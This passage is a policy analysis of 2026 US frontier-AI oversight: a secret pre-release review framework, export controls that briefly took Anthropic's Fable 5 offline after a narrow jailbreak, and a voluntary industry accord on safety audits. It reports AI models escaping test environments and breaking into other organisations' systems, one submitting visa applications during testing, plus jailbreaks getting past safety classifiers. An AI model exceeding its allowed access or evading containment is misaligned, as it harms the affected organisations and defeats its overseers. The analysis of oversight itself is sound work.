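Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. In mid-September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs.

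On October 30, the National Cyber Director's office replied that it would withhold all the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the agencies found 30 records totaling 60 pages and considered no part of them fit for release. One is a seven-page document dated July 31, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. There is no public sign that the White House had released the framework by early December.

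The government cited three exemptions for the framework. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, and exemption 5 covers privileged material such as internal advice.

The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's implication in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may quote the secret threshold. If it only quotes the threshold, they could normally black that out and release the rest. Exemption 5 also fits poorly, because it protects discussion before a decision, and courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide rules they are applying. Showing the document to outside companies weakens the claim further. The government's best reply may be that the July 31 version was still a proposal, but that would contradict its statement that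 the framework was complete.

The case for keeping the test itself secret is stronger. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train on it, and foreign intelligence services could learn which kinds of attack the agency considers most dangerous. Hackers might also use a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for a powerful unreleased model. Companies would be reluctant to share models if the models' technical details could become public.

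These reasons for secrecy do not apply to the review procedure, because rules about how long a review lasts, who conducts it or how a company can appeal would give an attacker little help. In a letter organized with the Center for Democracy and Technology, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework but asked for its standards, structure and operating details. The 28 signers included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, which seldom agree on regulation.

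Congress particularly needs the text because members were considering bills on the same subject. Outside researchers need it too. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy argues that researchers studying such behavior cannot tell whether the government's review tests for it.

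A related problem, according to AI Now Institute fellow Aya Ibrahim, is that the public can see neither the framework nor the evaluations. If either were public, outsiders could at least judge whether the rules were sensible or whether the tests were finding anything. The administration also reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while agencies set up the new process.

Publishing the procedure and keeping the benchmark classified would meet most of both sides' needs. The administration has not publicly explained why it rejected that option.

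### Which models have gone through it

No developer or agency has publicly confirmed that any model completed a review under the August framework. The government examined several models that summer, but the reviews that are public began before the framework existed.

| Model | What is public | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | The government had Anthropic strengthen their security after they were already on the market | June, before the framework |
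| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Officials previewed it and asked for a limited release | June and July, before the framework |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | Google said it gave the government early access | July, before the framework |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OpenAI's account of its preparations mentions no federal review | September, after the framework |

GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of how a staged release might work. Officials from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the launch. On June 26, the company released the model only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that the public got access 13 days later, on July 9, after the administration approved a broad release.

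Astra would be a natural candidate for the new process, since a threshold that excluded it would exclude almost every model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest level of danger. In tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI's account covers its safeguards, outside red-teaming and development delays but does not mention the government. In June, the company had publicly described the government's role in the GPT-5.6 launch. The omission is weak evidence that no review took place, since OpenAI may have been required not to discuss one. Protect Democracy alleged the same day that new models were going through the process, but it named none and had no access to the records.

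### Pressure on some companies, gaps for others

Critics disagree about whether the review is too strong or too weak. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had also attacked Biden's reporting requirement, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". The Congressional Research Service worries that the review will have gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are narrow.

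The GPT-5.6 launch supports Thierer's description. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. Two weeks earlier, BIS had issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so OpenAI's executives could see what a refusal might lead to even without a written threat.

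Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI nevertheless described its own limits as voluntary. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic directive, so fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole explanation. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the restrictions a short-term step toward wider availability and said the process should not become the "long-term default". This suggests that OpenAI would have preferred a normal launch but thought cooperation was the quickest way to get one.

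Section 3(c) offers less protection against this kind of pressure than it appears to. It states only that section 3 does not authorize a licensing requirement. Officials can still use their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The June 12 directive was based on export-control law, so it did not conflict with the clause. Arnold & Porter also points out that the order does not specify the consequences of declining, which leaves agencies free to create incentives for taking part.

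Ferren expects the leading laboratories to volunteer, if only to avoid harsher regulation later. A company would also be in a better position after a serious incident if it had let the NSA examine the model first.

The review probably works as a soft mandate for the largest closed-model developers, because they have government contracts, large businesses to protect and models that officials are watching. The pressure is much weaker on companies whose models trail the frontier, and the framework reportedly excludes developers of open models. The pressure also doesn't broaden the tests. Even a company that cooperates fully may release a model that the government hasn't checked for biological risks under this process, though CAISI may have done so under its own agreement.

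Another gap is that the 30 days are counted from a planned release, so there is no date to count from when a developer uses a powerful model only for its own research. Rosen and O'Brien wanted the NSA to include such models because companies deploy their best systems internally first, often long before release. The Hugging Face incident, about seven weeks after they wrote, involved models in internal testing.

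Informal pressure is also a poor substitute for a clear duty because a company that receives a request from the White House has to guess what will satisfy it, and its rivals may get different terms. Under a published rule, the company could read what it owes and go to court if officials demanded more. Thierer's objection and the Congressional Research Service's concern are both consistent with this, because a system that relies on pressure will be strict with some companies and require almost nothing of others.

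### How far the review binds anyone

The order directs federal agencies, and review is voluntary for developers. Under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that shared a model and suffered a leak would have to base a claim on another law or on an agreement with the government.

Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and U.S. law, which cannot by itself compel a company. The government has not identified a statute behind the framework. If the legal records that Protect Democracy requested show that the government claims stronger authority, the program may be less voluntary than its title suggests.

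The order sets no penalty for refusal. The practical consequences depend on how willing officials are to use other powers, and after June 12 no large developer could assume that they would not use them.

Agencies say they completed a framework on time, and they have briefed companies on it. It is not publicly known whether they finished the classified benchmark. There is also no public record of the NSA designating a model as covered, a company declining to participate, or a finding changing a release.

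A later president could revoke the order with a signature. Officials could also change the framework without revoking the order, and as long as the framework's text stays secret, only the agencies and the companies they brief would know about the change.

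## Halting a released model with export controls

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released that week. He used export-control law, not the new order or any other testing measure. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the forced withdrawal the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

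### The test before the release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main safeguard as a set of classifiers, which are small AI systems that act as filters. The company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well as harmful ones. With this "safety margin," a user who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only a harmless task.

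The government tested these safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK AI Security Institute, private groups and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get around them. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks were a problem for every developer.

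A person close to the company said the government had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No law required approval, so "approved" may mean only that officials had seen the test results and did not object.

### From a report to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

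Accounts of what happened next differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and that the company refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Reuters' source dated the administration's first contact to Friday, June 12, so the company may have had only hours to respond.

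Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

The restriction depended on a user's nationality, not location. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have enforced it, since a French student in Boston needed a license and an American in Paris did not. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so it switched both models off for everyone.

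The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor, pointed out that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the report (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. But he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

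Officials may have had a second concern. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That would explain restricting foreign access to Mythos better than the jailbreak does, but not why the public lost access to Fable 5.

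Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had found nothing unusual. When it gave other models the same problems, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If these results are correct, Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable 5 for this work, because a Chinese model could do it.

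The comparison is persuasive evidence about the harm described in the report, although Anthropic ran it and had an obvious interest in the result. It is weaker evidence about what the same technique might have achieved on harder problems. Anthropic says the underlying model is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so an official could reasonably worry that a small breach of its safeguards would lead to a larger one. However, thousands of hours of testing had found no general way to bypass those safeguards.

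Anthropic objected more broadly that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, "essentially halt all new model deployments". Its premise that new models can generally be jailbroken seems right, since a common jailbreak sometimes worked even on the American models in CAISI's 2025 tests. A government that wants to recall only some models therefore needs a way to decide how serious a jailbreak is, and Lutnick did not publish one.

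On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

### Two legal grounds

Export lawyers call a directive like Lutnick's an "is informed" letter. Commerce has sent these unpublished letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

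Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this section, the president leads a process in which agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Commerce Secretary then controls their export and can use interim measures, such as "informing a person that a license is required".

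A letter is therefore a permitted way to impose a control, but the power applies only to technology that agencies have first identified through a process with a public comment period. The government has not publicly pointed to such a process that covered these models. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick about this on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

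Commerce could answer that BIS asked for comments in 2018 on a list of candidate technologies that included AI, but a category that broad hardly identifies a particular kind of model. Commerce could also argue that an interim control is pointless if it has to wait for a slow process to finish. That makes practical sense, but the section limits interim controls to technology "identified" through the process. According to an export-control expert cited by Reuters, Commerce had never used this power before, so its reach was untested.

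The section also directs the secretary to consider which countries already face restrictions, who might use the technology, and for what purpose. Lutnick's letter treated Canada and Russia alike. He may have considered the difference between them and decided it did not matter, but he did not explain his reasoning.

The second ground is section 744.22 of the export regulations, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. Russia's GRU is one of the services listed.

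This ground fits the government's stated fear better and requires no public comment period. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear a factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using this ground to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

The government's best defense of the directive is that a GRU officer would not sign up under his own name and might open an account from Canada. But he might also use a stolen American identity, which the directive would not have stopped. The risk of false identities is at least as good a reason for strict identity checks as it is for a ban on Canadians.

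Section 744.22 also requires BIS to review license applications with a "presumption of denial", so applying for a license, the normal way to resume exports, was unlikely to work.

### Whether using a model is an export

Both grounds assume that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses its model. Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to it.

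Model weights are the best fit for export controls. The Biden administration put some weights under such controls in January 2025, in a rule that Trump's Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind. But the weights stay on the servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who can access the weights, not ordinary users.

Some of Fable 5's answers might also be covered by export rules, which apply to "technology", including information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a working cyberattack arguably meet that description. This would justify blocking those answers for foreign users, but not harmless ones such as recipes. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

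The claim that access alone counts as an export is the hardest to defend, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had spent years advising companies that remote use was generally not an export. BIS (2009) told one company that selling computing power over the internet was not subject to the export regulations and that the seller did not have to ask customers' nationality. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) states that a foreign customer who uses software on an American server without downloading it does not receive an export of software. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions, and another from 2011, were still on the BIS website.

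The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Its supporters evidently thought BIS needed this power.

None of this settles the question. Congress sometimes passes a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists. BIS added in 2014 that there "may be export of technology" even when no software is exported. The 2009 opinion concerned customers who ran their own programs on rented machines, where the seller could not see what they were doing. An AI model writes the answer itself, which makes it more like a consultant than a rented machine, and BIS treats technical assistance as something a company can export.

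Commerce could probably legally control some of what Fable 5 sent abroad. Its claim to control every foreign use of the model was much weaker, and a new law would have given it a stronger legal basis.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argues that the government exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act, as reported in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Congress exempted decisions under that Act from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger has to make a more basic claim like this one. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left little for a judge to order.

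### The partial release of June 26

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day after the shutdown. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's terms, which let both the listed organizations and Anthropic give their foreign employees access. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He did not explain how the company had resolved the concern about jailbreaks.

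So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. This order makes sense if officials trusted the users more than the safeguards. It also meant Commerce was choosing a private company's customers. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

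OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 the same day, though no public export-control letter required the limits. Officials approved about 20 companies to participate, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer. Techopedia relays a report that Lutnick had phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model publicly without prior approval.

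### How Fable 5 came back

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after 19 days offline. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that assessment included the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the shutdown. CAISI has not published its own account.

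Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models, and their safeguards, when the models advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It would assign staff to work with government testers, provide computing power for their tests, and quickly report significant jailbreaks. The company described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The computing power alone could be valuable to a center as small as CAISI, but it would come from a company whose models CAISI has to judge.

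With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it unlocks
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. A scale like this would have given both sides something definite to argue about on June 12. However, companies would write the scale, and the government would still have to decide what score justifies a recall.

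### Whether the government singled Anthropic out

The export controls naturally raised suspicion, because the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls, writing that "every passing day proves" that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

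Some evidence also points against a vendetta. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the controls ended within three weeks. Axios took the limits on GPT-5.6 as a sign that Anthropic was no longer the only target. Officials still treated OpenAI more gently, asking it to delay a launch rather than shutting down a product already in use. That may be partly because GPT-5.6 was not yet on the market. No public evidence proves that officials meant to punish Anthropic, but without published criteria they could not show that they would have treated another company the same way.

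Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics of AI regulation who often disagree with Anthropic, called the episode "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem" in a post quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. They predicted that unexplained controls would make companies "slow-walk" new models. Anthropic did not object to the government having power to block a dangerous release. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for such a power, with decisions based on outside assessments and safeguards against political favoritism.

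Anthropic had complied with the voluntary system by letting government testers examine the model before release and, by one account, had received their approval. Trump had declared on June 2 that his new review created no licensing requirement, but on June 12, three days after the model launched, Lutnick imposed one under an export law. A developer could reasonably conclude that cooperating with testers earns goodwill but doesn't ensure that it can keep a model on the market.

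Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control covering any model that has them. Developers would then know in advance whether they needed a license.

### How far the directive bound Anthropic

Judged by the five questions, the directive was the firmest federal measure applied to a frontier model between 2023 and 2026. It bound one company but affected every user of two models, including Americans, even though it did not restrict their access. The 2018 Act provided a plausible legal basis for part of the directive and a doubtful one for the rest.

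Refusing the order could have done Anthropic severe harm. A willful violation of the Act carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, far more than the penalty for ignoring a Defense Production Act survey. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which made it a bad time to defy a federal order. The company disagreed publicly but complied within hours.

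Lutnick imposed and withdrew the controls without a vote, a hearing or a public comment period. He could send another letter the same way to Anthropic or any other American developer.

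## The September 2026 accord on company controls and outside audits

On September 29, 2026, three months after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" the same day. Under the accord, which was much gentler than the controls, the companies promised to monitor their own models and to have outsiders check the monitoring.

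Trump was under pressure to act because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also called for a coordinated slowdown to allow more time for evaluating new models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him, according to Riley's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026), but none of the accord's four steps slows development.

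### What the companies signed

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and has fewer than 400 words by the count in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House has since listed Musk's company as SpaceX. All the companies except Musk's had joined the 2023 voluntary commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, among the first to make those commitments, did not sign the accord.

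Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. ("Alignment" means how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend.) Companies should also make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
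2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Suppose a company's test engineers operate a monitor meant to stop a model under test from reaching the open internet. The internal team might stage an escape to see whether the alarm goes off, and the outside auditor might examine the alarm records or stage its own escape. If the monitor fails, the directors learn of it from someone other than the engineers who built it.

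The example resembles incidents that companies had already reported. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got from an evaluation environment onto the internet and into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also reported testing incidents. A government test before release would not have prevented these accidents, because they happened while the companies were testing the models themselves. The accord's coverage of training therefore adds to the June review, whose 30 days are counted back from a planned release.

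### What the accord leaves open

The four steps resemble the way large public companies check their financial reporting, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and a board audit committee. That system works as well as it does largely because of rules that Congress and regulators added, many of them under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The accord has no equivalent for most of those rules.

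| Subject | Financial audits of large public companies | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | A board created by Congress sets them | The companies will meet regularly to develop them |
| Independence | Auditors may not sell a client bookkeeping and certain other services | No definition |
| Publication | The auditor's report appears in the company's annual report | Reports go to a board committee |
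| Timing | Every year | No dates or frequency |
| A bad result | The company must disclose a serious weakness in its controls | The committee ensures a fix, with no deadline |

Accounts differ on what the auditor assesses. According to Mascellino, it is the controls. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, it is whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which would mean testing the models. An accounting firm could assess the controls by checking that staff followed a procedure, but testing the models needs specialists who can get a model to misbehave. A company could hire either kind of firm and say that it had kept its promise.

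The companies will also choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who is too strict may lose a client. Companies normally choose and pay their financial auditors too, but a financial auditor who is too lenient can lose the right to practice. AI auditors have no regulator. They will also depend on the companies for access to internal records and to versions of models without safeguards, and the accord does not specify how much access is enough.

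The board committee's independence raises a similar difficulty. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who oppose him over a risky model. The companies could use the definition of an independent director that stock-market rules set for financial audit committees, but the accord does not require them to.

If an auditor found that a company's monitor missed half of a model's attempts to escape, the committee would have to make sure engineers fixed the monitor. The company could keep using the model in the meantime, and it would not have to tell its customers or the government.

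### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also compared it to a constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson, standing beside him, called it a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the principles.

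The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but the four steps do not require them to exchange audit reports. Rivals can police each other only if they can see what the others are doing. They would have some reason to press a careless competitor, since one company's accident could bring regulation on all of them, but they also have a reason to keep quiet, because each may have something to hide.

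The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and said they were committed to the measures regardless. Illinois legislators had already gone further with S.B. 315, which ML Strategies, a consulting firm, describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. The accord does not commit the companies to more than one audit.

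### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not name any members. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Riley lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, and Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks are outside advisers.

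The Force has nine members, so it may be what the ten-person board became, though Trump has not said so publicly. None of the nine comes from the Commerce Department, whose testing center has the most experience evaluating companies' models.

The Force does more than oversee the accord. Trump wrote in a post, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), that it is to keep the United States ahead and protect Americans' interests. Its charter calls for plans to respond to AI-enabled threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". A body that must both protect Americans and keep the country ahead may hesitate to publicize a leading company's failures. Clayton had already rejected a slowdown and told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

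The Force's first action concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The Force's leaders responded by warning every AI company that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The accord does not require companies to notify the government of anything. Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, are to run a working group on the accord itself.

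On October 15, the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027. Clayton has promised a report by then on risks and opportunities, including how the government handles companies' disclosures of security breaches. Any recommendations would cover what agencies can do under their existing powers.

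At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a separate risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, gives its three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications
- model control and accountability

The last of these puts loss of control back on the federal agenda, after the Action Plan's passage on testing left it out. The advisers could examine whether outside audits are a good way to detect loss of control. Neither report appeared to be public by early December.

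### The dates set in December

On November 8, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. Leaders of the Force partly addressed this on December 3, when they met the six companies and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the list that the White House published that evening.

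| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

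These dates make it possible to identify a company that does nothing. However, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who started at once would have little to measure the controls against. No date requires the auditor to finish, so the board committees could meet at the end of January without any audit findings to read. The companies promised only that they "will aim" to hold those meetings, in the White House's words quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

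As of December 6, no signatory appears to have named an auditor hired under the accord, though the deadline was still more than three weeks away. The White House's list does not require a company to publish the auditor's name or the terms of the job, and without that information, outsiders will have trouble judging whether the auditor is independent.

### Common practice or self-testing

A defender of the accord would say that it makes the better companies' practices standard. Several signatories already ran internal risk reviews and let outsiders test their models, but practice varied widely, as the study of the 2023 commitments found. The accord gives final responsibility to the directors, who can overrule a chief executive eager to release a model. It also leaves daily monitoring to the companies, because no federal office could watch every training run at six companies.

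The opposing view is that the government has handed its job to the industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety, where federal officials run crash tests themselves, publish the data and set national standards. Under the accord, the AI company hires the outside auditor who checks its controls, and the company keeps the report.

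Political donations make this arrangement harder to trust. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. A published audit would reduce suspicion that officials might overlook a failure at OpenAI, though the donation does not show that they would.

The accord left in place the June review and the testing center's agreements with four of the signatories, so calling it a "replacement" overstates what has happened so far. The other two signatories, Meta and Nvidia, have no publicly announced agreement with the center, and the accord does not give them one. The stronger criticism is that a company's auditors may find exactly what federal testers need to know, but nothing obliges the company to pass it on. Sending the audit reports to the testing center in confidence would help the two kinds of checking support each other, with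 little burden on the companies.

### How far the accord binds anyone

The accord is not legally binding. It sets expectations for six companies and leaves out other developers, including Microsoft and Amazon. The four steps include no task for federal agencies, though the Force has since taken one on.

No statute backs the accord, but existing law might apply to a company that signs it and then deceives the public. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC, whose chairman is now a vice chair of the Force, has brought many cases against companies that broke their published privacy promises. It would find it hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the signatories used, but much easier to prove that a company had falsely claimed to hire an auditor.

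There is no stated penalty for refusing to sign the accord or for breaking the promise in it. Trump argued that the companies themselves are at stake if something goes wrong, but that was equally true before they signed. Executives probably have more reason to worry about the June export-control letter than about the accord.

It is too early to judge whether the companies have carried out the accord, because none of the agreed dates had arrived by early December. The government has set up the Force and obtained a timetable, but the White House has not published a way to verify whether anyone meets it.

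Any signatory can leave the accord without permission, and a later president can dissolve the Force. A company's contract with an auditor would be slightly more durable, because ending it early might require notice or payment.
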